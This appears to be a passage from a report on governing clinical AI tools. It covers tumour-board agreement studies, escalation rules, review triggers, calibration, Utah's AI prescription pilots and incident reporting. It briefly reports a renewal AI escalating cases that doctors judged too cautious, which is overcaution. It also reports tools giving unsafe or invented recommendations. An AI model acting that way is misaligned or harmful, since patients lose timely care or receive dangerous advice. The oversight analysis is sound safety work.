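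Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Role of AI with Tumor Boards* (2019) describes a retrospective review of 1,000 board cases. Clinicians changed their decision in 13.6% of them after reading an AI product's output. The reason was a newer treatment in 55% of the changed cases, a more personalised one in 30%, and new information from genetic and other patient data in 15%. An executive at IBM Watson Health, which had a commercial interest in such products, wrote the article. He gives no figures on whether the 136 patients did better, and a newer treatment can be worse for a frail patient.

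*Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions*, from the European Society for Medical Oncology, mentions two studies that found fewer errors and more agreement among professionals who had AI support. The reduction in errors would be a real benefit if independent experts counted the errors. More agreement is weaker evidence of benefit, because doctors who all follow the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong.

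### HemaGuide: 555 cases from another hospital

Most studies compare the AI's plan with a decision the board made without seeing that plan. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) did this with HemaGuide, a language-model tool for blood diseases built in Heidelberg. HemaGuide turns the doctors' case document into a structured summary and then takes one of three routes. It follows a guideline flowchart in standard cases, looks up similar past cases and recent research in complicated ones, and analyses mutations when the document includes genetic results. The past cases come from more than 2,000 discussions at Heidelberg's own tumour boards.

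The external test used cases from Munich University Hospital. The researchers excluded 150, including 87 that lacked diagnostic information, which left 555. Two haematologists gave each of HemaGuide's plans up to 4 points for matching the board's drugs, 2 for matching the aim of treatment, and 4 for adapting the dose and risks to the patient. A score of 8 or more counted as agreement with the board, which HemaGuide's plans reached in 454 cases (81.8%). The agreement rate was 91% for myeloma and related diseases, 85% for leukaemias, 79% for lymphomas and 70% for the few conditions that weren't cancer.

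Zoller and colleagues also ran the tool in Heidelberg for a month without showing the board its output. The tool processed each case the day before the meeting. Of 92 consecutive cases, 64 met the inclusion criteria, and the tool agreed with the board in 53 of those 64 (82.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 72% and 90%.

These results are good evidence that HemaGuide can predict what a university board in Germany will recommend. The Munich result matters more than the Heidelberg one, because a tool that looks up a board's past decisions should more easily match that board's next decision. The results don't apply to an ordinary chatbot. In a separate test on 15 cases, the underlying language model matched the board in none when used alone, and in 13 as part of the full system.

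Under the scoring rule, an unsafe plan can count as agreement with the board. A plan with the right drugs and the right aim has 6 points, so it needs only 2 of the 4 points for dosing and risk to qualify. For the invented lymphoma patient, the board might choose the same drugs as HemaGuide but at a lower dose to protect his heart. If the scorers gave HemaGuide's full-dose plan half of the dosing and risk points, it would still count as agreement.

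### The Hyderabad study: 106 cases across 21 tumour sites

Researchers at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, tested ChatGPT on a wider range of cancers. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes their prospective, blinded study, in which the tumour board and ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 or GPT-5, evaluated the same 106 cases in parallel. The researchers scored agreement on each patient's main clinical question, giving 2 points for full agreement, 1 for partial and 0 for none.

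| Result | Share of cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 54.7% | 58 |
| Partial agreement, AI's plan preferred | 19.8% | 21 |
| Partial agreement, board's plan preferred | 13.2% | 14 |
| No agreement | 12.3% | 13 |

The average score was 1.42 out of 2, or 71% of the maximum. The 71% isn't comparable with HemaGuide's 82%, which is the share of cases that passed a threshold. In Hyderabad, 55% of cases would pass if only full agreement counted, and 88% if partial agreement also counted. The results also combine two models, so they don't show how GPT-5 did on its own, which a hospital considering it needs to know.

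Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure (1.74) and lower on the choice of drugs (1.40). An AI could therefore look reliable in a study of the general direction of treatment but do worse when a doctor needs a prescription.

The comparison of partly matching plans is the most interesting result, because it doesn't depend on the board being right. The AI's plan was judged preferable in 21 of these 35 cases. How much that favours the AI depends on who judged the plans and whether they knew which plan was the AI's. The 13 cases without any agreement matter more for safety, and the published summary figures don't show whether the AI's plans there were dangerous.

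### What 82% agreement leaves unknown

A tool that agrees with the board 82% of the time disagrees in 18 of every 100 cases. Those 18 cases can differ from one tool to another, as two hypothetical tools show.

| Independent experts' verdict on the disagreement | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Both plans were acceptable | 12 | 5 |
| The AI's plan was better | 3 | 1 |
| The AI's plan was worse, but the harm would be minor | 3 | 4 |
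| The AI's plan could have killed the patient | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

A hospital could reasonably show Tool A to its board, but it should refuse Tool B. To tell them apart, it needs a blinded expert review, like the one for a silent run, that records how much harm each error could do, what caused it and which patients it affected. If eight dangerous plans were all for frail patients over 80, the hospital might be justified in excluding that group, but eight scattered errors with no common cause would be harder to prevent.

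Zoller and colleagues sorted the disagreements by type. In Munich, 57% of the 101 disagreements involved a different treatment that was still consistent with guidelines. The remaining 43 or so fell into other categories, including overtreatment, undertreatment, missed contraindications and staging errors. Two outputs contained invented facts. In the silent month, only 4 of the 11 disagreements involved alternatives consistent with guidelines. The categories are useful, but a hospital would still need to know how much harm each of the remaining plans could have done.

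In *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model*, which covered 610 patients in Ankara, two expert oncologists reviewed the cases in which the model's plan matched the board's poorly. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared the AI's plans with German guidelines as well as with the board's. Of the AI's 30 plans, 21 followed the guidelines fully, 4 deviated slightly and 5 had major deviations. A count of major deviations is more useful to a safety reviewer than an average score, although a good doctor sometimes has reason to depart from a guideline.

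The 82 cases where the board and the AI agreed also need checking, because both can make the same mistake. This is more likely if both read the same incomplete summary, or if the AI draws on the board's past decisions. Finding no unsafe suggestions in a small sample is weak evidence that the rest are safe. If 10 of the 82 were unsafe, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. With only 100 cases, experts should check them all.

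### The board as a yardstick

Boards differ in their decisions, which Zoller and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. An AI that agrees with one board on 82% of cases is doing about as well as anyone could if a second board would agree with the first on only 80%, but poorly if the second board would agree on 95%. The haematologists who scored HemaGuide in Munich agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.93), which shows that they applied the scoring rule consistently but not that a second board would have made the same decisions. A hospital group could measure how much its boards differ by giving the same anonymised cases to two of them.

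Agreement is also easier to achieve when there are few treatments to choose from. In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, a language model chose the same broad type of treatment as the board for 119 of 125 patients with pancreatic cancer (95%). These included all 22 patients whose cancer had spread, a stage at which there are few options. The study also covered fewer than half of the 269 cases the board had discussed, and how the other cases differed was unknown.

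*The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a systematic review covering many cancers and models, reported agreement ranging from 16% to 100%. A third of the studies had a high level of bias. The reviewers found that models sometimes suggested too much treatment for frail patients, gave different answers to the same case, and occasionally made potentially fatal recommendations. A hospital could learn little about its own tool from an average across such studies.

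Even perfect agreement with a board wouldn't show that patients do well, because that depends on how good the board's decisions are. The evidence on boards themselves is incomplete. *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features* (Russo, Giacobini and Lentini, 2026) combined 78 studies of treatments that molecular boards had recommended. In the randomised trials, these treatments reduced the risk of the disease progressing by 27%. The estimated reduction in deaths was 13%, but the interval ran from a 24% reduction to a 1% increase, so it is unclear from these trials whether patients lived longer.

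An AI that copied such a board exactly would be subject to the same uncertainty. To learn whether the tool helps, researchers would have to compare patients whose boards use it with patients whose boards don't. HemaGuide's developers are preparing a clinical trial on quality of care and long-term outcomes, according to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) announcement *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*.

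### Watson for Oncology

Hospitals have previously relied on figures for how often an AI system's suggestions agreed with doctors' decisions. IBM developed Watson for Oncology in the 2010s with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system listed treatment options for a patient, and hospitals in several Asian countries compared those options with their own boards' decisions.

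Watson's rate of agreement with the board was often high, but it varied with the hospital and the disease. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites an Indian comparison in which Watson agreed with the board in 93% of breast cancer cases and 96% of lung cancer cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports agreement in 91% of 250 colorectal cases in Shanghai. For lung cancer, one study in the review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* found only 66% agreement. For stomach cancer, one study found 54.5%, and another found 41.5% or 87.5%, depending on how agreement was counted.

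Cost was the main reason for disagreement in a Chinese comparison, and differences in Thailand often came from regional guidelines. Such disagreements had little to do with whether the treatment was medically right. A board that rejects a drug its patients can't afford may be making a good decision, even though suggesting the same drug could be reasonable where insurance covers it.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson. It also reported that the developers had trained Watson largely on hypothetical cases written by a small number of doctors, not on real patient records. IBM later withdrew from the business and in 2022 sold much of its health data division. The high agreement rates and the reports of unsafe advice can both be accurate, because a tool can match the board in nine cases out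 of ten and give dangerous advice in the tenth. Hospitals would have been more likely to notice the unsafe advice if they had examined each disagreement for possible harm.

### Whether AI suggestions need a panel's approval

In the programmes described in this section, boards review the AI's plans as part of ordinary case discussion, or researchers compare the plans with the board's decisions. None of the programmes requires panel approval just because a suggestion comes from AI. Oxford's pilot of TrustedMDT first tests the system on anonymised cases and then simulates board meetings, and clinicians make the final decision. Berman's proposed workflow comes closest to such a requirement, because the panel reviews and refines each AI recommendation, but a molecular board would discuss those patients anyway.

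A hospital would do better to base the panel requirement on the treatment decision than on whether AI was involved. A transplant for a man with a weak heart should go to a panel whether a doctor or an AI suggested it, and a routine antibiotic doesn't need one in either case. A rule that covered only AI suggestions would also be easy to avoid, since a doctor could present the suggestion as their own.

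A hospital could still use its board to monitor the AI by hiding the tool's plans until the board had decided, then having the board review any disagreements. HemaGuide's silent month produced 11 disagreements, which would take 55 minutes to review at five minutes each. The board could reopen a case if the AI's plan included something important that the board had missed, and it would gradually learn what kinds of mistakes the tool makes. It would also have to review a few cases where it agreed with the tool, since errors they shared would not show up as disagreements.

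Treatment plans that change after the meeting need a separate rule. *Breast Cancer Multi‐Disciplinary Team Meetings in a Resource‐Constrained System* recommends that the board discuss a patient again when the plan changes. Suppose the board has chosen gentler chemotherapy for the man with lymphoma, and three weeks later an AI tool in the outpatient clinic suggests the intensive treatment. The clinic doctor may not know about the heart scan that persuaded the board, so one doctor's sign-off shouldn't be enough to overturn its decision.

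## Deciding which suggestions to escalate, to whom and how fast

A clinic doctor whose AI tool contradicts a tumour board's plan needs to know whom to ask, how long to wait and what to give the patient in the meantime. The hospital has to settle these points in advance, because a doctor treating a sick patient at night can't negotiate them. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* lists unclear escalation rules among the gaps in oversight of AI tools that carry out several steps with little human review.

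### The escalation path

The table shows a possible escalation path for the example tool. The time limits are invented, and each hospital would have to fit them to its own staffing. If the first person hasn't answered halfway through the time limit, the case goes to the deputy.

| Who decides | Deputy | Limit if urgent | Limit if not urgent | Safe default when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
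| Treating doctor | Doctor on call for the ward | 10 minutes | 4 hours | The suggestion stays unreleased and the case moves up |
| Pharmacist or infectious-disease specialist | On-call colleague, by phone | 15 minutes | 8 hours | Current treatment continues and the case moves up |
| Senior physician | Second senior physician on the rota | 15 minutes | 24 hours | The treating doctor gives the drug that the hospital guideline names for this uncertainty |
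| Panel | Its chair and one specialist | Not used | 7 days | The interim treatment continues, and nobody starts anything irreversible |

The urgent limits add up to 40 minutes. Guidelines for septic shock call for antibiotics within about an hour, which leaves the ward about 20 minutes to prepare and give the drug. The clock has to start when the suggestion appears, because if each limit began only when a reviewer opened the message, the patient could wait indefinitely.

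A hospital should never release a suggestion just because a reviewer hasn't responded. But withholding treatment can also be unsafe, so pharmacists and specialists should write default instructions in advance for common uncertainties, such as an unknown allergy or failing kidneys.

Gaube and colleagues point out that people who take over a decision from an AI system need to know enough about the situation to do so safely. The doctor who escalates a suggestion should therefore state the question, the fact in doubt, the patient's current treatment and when an answer is needed. A pharmacist who is asked only "Is this OK?" has to read the chart from the beginning.

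### Nights, emergencies and disagreements

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the example tool suggests a penicillin for a woman in septic shock. Her record mentions a bad reaction to an unnamed antibiotic, and no pharmacist works after midnight. The doctor should call the on-call specialist and the senior physician at the same time, because going up the escalation path one step at a time would be slower. If neither answers within 15 minutes, the doctor should give the guideline's drug for an unclear allergy. A specialist should review the choice before the second dose, while changing the drug is still easy.

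A hospital that can't staff the second step at night could share an on-call pharmacist with neighbouring hospitals or limit what the tool may suggest after midnight. Flagged suggestions that aren't urgent can wait until morning, as long as a named person reviews them all.

When the treating doctor and the pharmacist disagree, each should write down their reasons, and the senior physician should decide within the limit. Until then the patient gets a treatment they both accept, or the default if they can't agree on one. The tool's suggestion shouldn't count as a vote, because a doctor who agrees with it may have got the idea from it. If the pharmacist still considers the chosen drug dangerous, a second senior physician should look at the case. A senior physician who wants to depart from a panel's plan should send the case back to the panel, unless the patient can't wait.

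### What should trigger a second review

Doctors escalate the cases they have doubts about, but they can't escalate an error they haven't noticed. Automatic triggers cover some of these errors.

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or procedure class | Any antibiotic that can damage the kidneys | Easy to program and explain | Misses a dangerous dose of an ordinary drug |
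| Patient vulnerability | Poor kidney function, pregnancy | Covers the patients whom errors harm most | Depends on an accurate record |
| Model uncertainty | A low confidence score | Can find unusual cases that nobody listed | Misses confident mistakes |
| Conflict with a guideline | A course twice the usual length | Gives the reviewer a concrete question | Some departures are right, and some guidelines are old |
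| Conflict with the clinician | The doctor had chosen another drug | Doesn't rely on the model's own score | Misses errors that both make |
| Missing evidence | No kidney result since yesterday | Finds gaps that mislead tool and doctor alike | Somebody must define which facts are essential |

In the invented silent run, patients with poor kidney function received 50 of the 500 suggestions and 6 of the 20 unsafe ones. At those rates, a trigger on kidney function alone would flag about 20 suggestions a day and catch about 2.4 of the 8 unsafe ones.

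In the same run, the doctor independently made a safe choice in 15 of the 20 cases where the tool's choice was unsafe. Escalating every suggestion that conflicted with the doctor's choice would have caught all 15, equivalent to 6 of the 8 unsafe suggestions a day. This works only if doctors record a plan before they see the suggestion, and the workload depends on how often they and the tool choose different but equally good drugs.

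Escalation triggers have to suit the tool. Ferreira, Tukaiev and Giannouli (2026), in *Governing Generative AI for Healthy Ageing*, propose a framework for AI tools that older people use. Their example triggers include a confidence score below 0.70, advice about medication, inconsistent answers to repeated prompts and no traceable source. In one scenario, an 82-year-old with mild cognitive impairment asks a chatbot whether to stop a sleeping medicine because of dizziness, and a professional has to approve the answer before the patient sees it. Medication advice is a useful trigger for a chatbot that mostly offers company, but it would flag all 200 of the example tool's suggestions.

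People should also be able to trigger a review. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, a company with a state pilot for AI prescription renewals, to pass a patient to a clinician at once if the AI detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. A hospital could likewise let nurses, pharmacists and patients request a review.

### Calibration and the 0.70 cut-off

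A confidence score is a useful trigger for escalation only if the hospital knows what the score means. A tool is well calibrated if about 70% of the suggestions it scores at 0.70 turn out to be right. The hospital also needs to know what counts as "right", because a model trained on past prescriptions may only be estimating how likely a doctor is to choose the same drug.

Ferreira and colleagues offer 0.70 only as an illustrative value, which each institution needs to calibrate. To do this, a hospital can group suggestions from a silent run by score and compare the scores with the experts' verdicts. The table gives invented results for 1,000 of the example tool's suggestions.

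| Confidence score | Suggestions | Average score | Unsafe if well calibrated | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 50 | 0.60 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.70 to below 0.90 | 150 | 0.80 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.90 and above | 800 | 0.98 | 16 | 18 |

The tool's lower scores understate how safe the suggestions are. Its highest scores are about right, but so many suggestions receive them that they include 18 of the 40 unsafe ones. A cut-off of 0.70 would flag 10 suggestions a day and catch 2 of the 8 unsafe ones. Raising it to 0.90 would flag 40 a day and catch 4.4. Any cut-off may miss some of the rest, because an allergy mentioned in a scanned letter won't lower the score if the model never reads those letters.

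Statisticians can rescale the scores to match local results. This changes what a score of 0.70 means but normally leaves the suggestions in the same order, so it doesn't make the tool better at separating safe suggestions from unsafe ones. The hospital should choose a cut-off by counting how many unsafe suggestions each possible cut-off would catch and how many reviews it would create. If 10 of the 50 suggestions in the lowest group were unsafe, the true unsafe rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

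The same cut-off can also create very different workloads. In *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026), five separately trained networks estimated the long-term benefit of each possible treatment. The software requested expert review when the standard deviation of the five estimates exceeded about 20% of their average for at least one treatment. This happened in 13.1% of cases with simulated patients and 39.9% of cases with records of ovarian cancer patients. At 200 suggestions a day and six minutes a review, those rates would mean about 2.6 and 8 hours of work a day, respectively.

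Qin and colleagues attribute the higher rate to real clinical uncertainty. Sparse data may also have contributed, because the cancer records covered 587 patients and 47 treatment combinations. The study used a statistical model in place of the expert, so it measured how many cases the trigger would send to doctors, but not how well doctors would decide them. Five networks trained on the same records can also all make the same mistake.

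### How much a second review adds

Suppose a rule that combines several triggers flags 30 of the example tool's 200 daily suggestions, including 6 of the 8 unsafe ones. Suppose also that treating doctors miss 40% of unsafe suggestions, twice the share in the invented pilot, and that a pharmacist who reviews the flagged suggestions misses 20% of the unsafe ones that the doctor missed.

With sign-off alone, 3.2 unsafe suggestions a day get through (8 × 0.4). With the second review, the doctor misses 2.4 of the 6 flagged ones, and the pharmacist then misses 0.48 of those. The doctor also misses 0.8 of the 2 that the rule didn't flag, so 1.28 a day get through in total. The general formula is:

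U = N × e × m₁ × [(1 − s) + s × m₂]

U is the number of unsafe suggestions that get through each day. The hospital has to measure the other five inputs.

| Input | Example tool | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| N, suggestions a day | 200 | The tool's log |
| e, share that are unsafe | 4% | Expert review of a random sample |
| s, share of unsafe suggestions that the rule flags | 75% | Expert review of flagged and unflagged samples |
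| m₁, share of unsafe suggestions that the first reviewer misses | 40% | Planted cases, or expert review of accepted suggestions |
| m₂, share of those misses that the second reviewer also misses | 20% | Second reviews of unsafe cases that the first reviewer accepted |

The last input is the easiest to get wrong. A pharmacist who catches 80% of all unsafe suggestions may do much worse on the ones a doctor has already missed, because those are harder to spot or because both reviewers rely on the same blank field. If the pharmacist misses 60% of those, 2.24 unsafe suggestions a day get through, and the second review stops only half as many as it would at an 80% catch rate. The hospital can make the two checks more independent by hiding the doctor's decision from the pharmacist at first and having the pharmacist consult a different source.

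The formula also assumes that doctors miss flagged and unflagged errors equally often, but a rule is most valuable when it flags the errors doctors tend to overlook. If doctors missed a third of the flagged errors and 60% of the unflagged ones, they would still miss 3.2 a day, but 1.6 of those would now get past both checks.

Each second review takes six minutes, so 30 a day take three hours. The next table compares this with other ways to use a pharmacist who misses 20%.

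| Second review of | Hours a day | Unsafe suggestions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.2 |
| 30 chosen at random | 3 | 2.8 |
| 30 flagged by the rule | 3 | 1.28 |
| 30 flagged by the rule, with nobody available at night | 2.25 | 1.76 |
| All 200 | 20 | 0.64 |

The fourth row assumes that a quarter of all suggestions, of flagged suggestions and of unsafe suggestions come at night. Reviewing everything would halve the number of unsafe suggestions that get through, but it would take 17 more hours a day. A pharmacist who reads 200 suggestions also probably won't stay as attentive as one who reads 30.

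Adding another trigger also takes more of the pharmacist's time. If a low-confidence trigger flagged 25 more suggestions a day, one of them unsafe, reviewing them would take another two and a half hours. That would prevent 0.32 unsafe orders a day (1 × 0.4 × 0.8), or about one every three days. The extra time may be justified if the error could be fatal, but not if it would lead to one unnecessary day of treatment.

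Second reviewers can introduce errors too. Of the 30 flagged suggestions, 24 are sound. If the pharmacist turned 5% of those into unsafe orders, that would add 1.2 unsafe orders a day, offsetting most of the 1.92 the second review prevents. If the doctor and pharmacist made similar mistakes, so that the review prevented only 0.96, it would add more unsafe orders than it prevented.

### How well Utah's renewal AI sorts its cases

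In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah in which an AI chatbot handles requests to renew prescriptions. The patients live at home and already take the medicine for a chronic condition. The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The pilot also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring (Medical Economics, 2026). If a case is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside guidelines, the AI must pass it to a doctor (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

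TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months, when a doctor reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this comes to:

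| | Doctor thought the case was ready for renewal or the escalation too cautious | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

By the doctors' judgement, about 258 requests in 1,000 needed more attention, and the AI escalated 193 of them, or 75%. These figures are approximate because they count a doctor's request for more information as an escalation. The state's AI office called the extra caution appropriate for a new system. The 65 cases that the AI would have renewed are a greater concern, although a doctor may want a laboratory result even when the renewal would have caused no harm.

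These figures have other weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each request on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a symptom it never asked about.

When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it had received two monthly reports. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the company's analysis rated the disagreements between AI and doctors no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit.

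Doctors in this pilot review a request whether or not the AI escalates it. On a ward, deferring can leave patients untreated, as it did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, so an escalated suggestion should include a clear statement that the patient may still need treatment.

### Checking the suggestions that nobody flagged

A hospital that reviews only flagged suggestions can't learn what its flagging rule misses. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Grow Therapy samples its clients' conversations with an AI coach they use between therapy sessions. A separate language model scores every conversation. Clinicians review safety events first, look at low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often than others, and add a random sample of unflagged ones as a baseline.

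Their reviews showed that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. The company changed the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report that unnecessary interruptions fell while the system still detected real concerns as well as before. Several of these researchers work for the company, and coaching is very different from prescribing antibiotics, but a hospital could use the same sampling method.

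One argument against having clinicians review everything is that research on vigilance shows people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. This argument is strongest for long queues of similar items and weaker for a ward doctor who has to examine the patient anyway.

For the example tool, suppose second reviewers find 180 unsafe suggestions among the 900 that the rule flags in a 30-day month. Experts also check a random 300 of the 5,100 unflagged suggestions and find 4 unsafe ones. At that rate, about 68 of the unflagged suggestions would be unsafe, so the rule caught about 73% of all unsafe suggestions (180 out of 248). Because the estimate depends on only 4 cases, the true figure could be from about 51% to 87%, and the hospital would need several months of results to know s with any precision. The check takes 30 hours at six minutes per suggestion.

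The experts should see flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without labels, so that they examine both with equal care. When the same error keeps appearing, it also calls for tool escalation.

### When full review may be relaxed

In Utah's pilots, doctors first review every case before the prescription goes out, then review cases afterwards, and finally review only random samples.

| Company and use | Review before sending | Review after sending | Final stage | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
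|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients, or 250 prescriptions per drug class | Next 1,000 patients | Random sample | "Consistent safety" |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health, acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10%, monthly | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

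Accounts differ on the size of Doctronic's first stage. The pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems says it covered 250 patients in all, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* give 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The difference matters for safety because, if 250 patients were spread evenly over ten drug classes, doctors would have checked only 25 prescriptions in each, and finding no errors in 25 is still compatible with an error rate of about 11%.

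Nolla's pilot, the newest of the three, began in October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the company can advance only if its AI misses no hard stops, which are reasons a patient must not have the drug. This is a sensible addition, but the test is weak if few hard stops occur. If 10 of the first 100 patients had one, an AI that misses one in five hard stops would still pass about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

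Reviewers' agreement with a tool is a poor measure for deciding when to relax review, for the same reason that a low override rate is hard to interpret. A reviewer who rejected every unsafe suggestion from the example tool and accepted all the others would agree with it 96% of the time, while a reviewer who accepted everything would agree 100% of the time. If the hospital required 98% agreement before relaxing review, the tool could meet that threshold only with the careless reviewer. The hospital should instead base the decision on independent experts' verdicts on the final orders.

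It also matters who does the checking. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, since a renewal request can give someone the chance to notice a worsening illness. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the board before its pilot began and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the pilot's reviews. A hospital could likewise let its pharmacy committee, rather than the tool's sponsor, choose the reviewers.

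Utah's stages don't transfer directly to a ward, because a weekly review that can catch a poorly chosen acne cream before it does much harm would come days too late for a dose of gentamicin given to a man with failing kidneys. The hospital should therefore keep the treating doctor's sign-off and relax only the pilot's initial rule that a pharmacist check every suggestion.

For the example tool, the pharmacist could move from checking all suggestions to checking the flagged ones once three conditions are met: experts have measured the rule's catch rate on several hundred unflagged suggestions, the results include nights and weekends, and the upper limit for unsafe final orders is below the maximum the committee set in advance. Drugs that can cause permanent harm with one dose would stay under full review. In later stages, the sample of unflagged suggestions could shrink, but never to zero.

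The hospital should at the same time write down what will trigger a return to full review. A severe error, a jump in the unsafe rate, the loss of night cover or a new version of the tool should restore full review the same day, without waiting for a committee meeting.

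## Reporting a faulty tool, pausing it and bringing it back

Returning to full review helps only if reviewers can recognise the tool's mistakes. When the tool develops a fault, somebody has to report it, find the cause and decide whether the wards should keep using it. The table lists these steps, with invented time limits for a serious fault.

| Step | Who takes it | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
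| Capture the problem | Whoever notices it | Before the shift ends | A safety report with the patient, the time and the suggestion |
| Recognise that AI was involved | Patient safety officer | 1 hour | The tool's name and version, from its log |
| Grade the severity | A clinician trained to review AI events | 1 hour | The worst harm the fault could do if it continued |
| Restrict or pause the tool | A named person on duty | At once | No new suggestions for the patients at risk |
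| Tell users and the vendor | Technology owner | 30 minutes after the pause | A notice on every screen that shows the tool, and a call to the vendor |
| Investigate | Clinical and technology owners, with an independent reviewer | First findings in 1 day | The cause, and when it began |
| Search for affected patients | Clinical owner and pharmacy | Starts the same day | A list of patients to examine and inform |
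| Return or withdraw the tool | AI governance committee or its delegates | After testing | A written decision with reasons |

A hospital should restrict a tool with a serious fault before investigating it, because a tool that makes 200 suggestions a day would otherwise make about 50 more during a six-hour investigation. If the fault is minor, such as a slow screen, the investigation can come first.

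The severity grade should reflect the harm the fault could do to future patients. When a pharmacist stops an overdose, the patient is unharmed, so staff might rank the event low on an ordinary incident form. Gaube and colleagues recommend judging a problem that could recur by its scale, persistence and clinical impact. By that standard, an overdose that the tool will suggest again for every patient with failing kidneys ranks high, even if staff caught the first one.

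A widespread fault may produce only one report. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) describes a nurse who noticed that her pager wasn't receiving heart-monitor alarms. She tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none of them worked. The outage affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed it. The fault didn't involve AI, but it shows why investigators shouldn't treat a lack of reports from other wards as evidence that a tool works there.

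### Why AI faults go unreported

In a preliminary search published in October 2025, Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority found very few reports that described AI as a cause. The agency's data director says in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that reports more often describe AI catching a problem, such as a fracture that a radiologist had missed. The state's database should be a good place to look for AI faults, because hospitals have to report events that harmed nobody as well as those that did. Health care facilities there filed 326,672 reports in 2025 (Patient Safety Authority, 2026).

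The low count is weak evidence that AI tools are safe. Patients and families often notice ordinary errors first, but a patient given the wrong antibiotic has no reason to suspect software, and staff may not know that a tool proposed the drug. When a pharmacist stops an overdose that a tool suggested, it looks like the doctor's mistake, so one software fault could pass for unrelated mistakes on several wards. Analysts can also miss a report that doesn't mention AI or the product's name, so the Pennsylvania agency asks staff to include both.

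Staff can't report an AI error they haven't noticed. In simulations, 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient, according to Raj Ratwani, who directs human-factors research at the American health system MedStar Health. He gave the figure at an event covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The safety nonprofit ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The 35% figure is striking because most respondents had jobs that require them to know about errors, but the sample is too small and specialised to give a national rate.

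It is also unclear what staff should report. Jones asks whether a clinician's rejection of an AI recommendation as clinically inappropriate counts as an event. If every such rejection needed a full report, staff would soon stop filing them. Pennsylvania's hospitals file about 32 reports per 1,000 patient days, so a hospital with 500 inpatients would file about 16 a day. Reporting the example tool's 8 unsafe suggestions a day would increase that by half.

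A button marked "unsafe" on the rejection screen would let doctors record an unsafe suggestion in a second, and the hospital could count these records automatically. Staff would then file a full report only when an unsafe suggestion became an order, could have caused serious harm, or resembled one they had seen before.

For these fuller reports, *From model failure to system harm* proposes recording the product and version, the state of the input data, the output, the user's response, what happened next and, where possible, how many times people used the tool. Without that count, a hospital can't tell whether a rise in reports means more errors or just more use.

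### Duke Health's reporting system

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms. Its staff report AI-related safety events through their existing system for patient safety events, with a flag to mark that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues explain that when a report is flagged, an AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the ordinary review. They work with the clinical owner and model owner, who are accountable for the tool.

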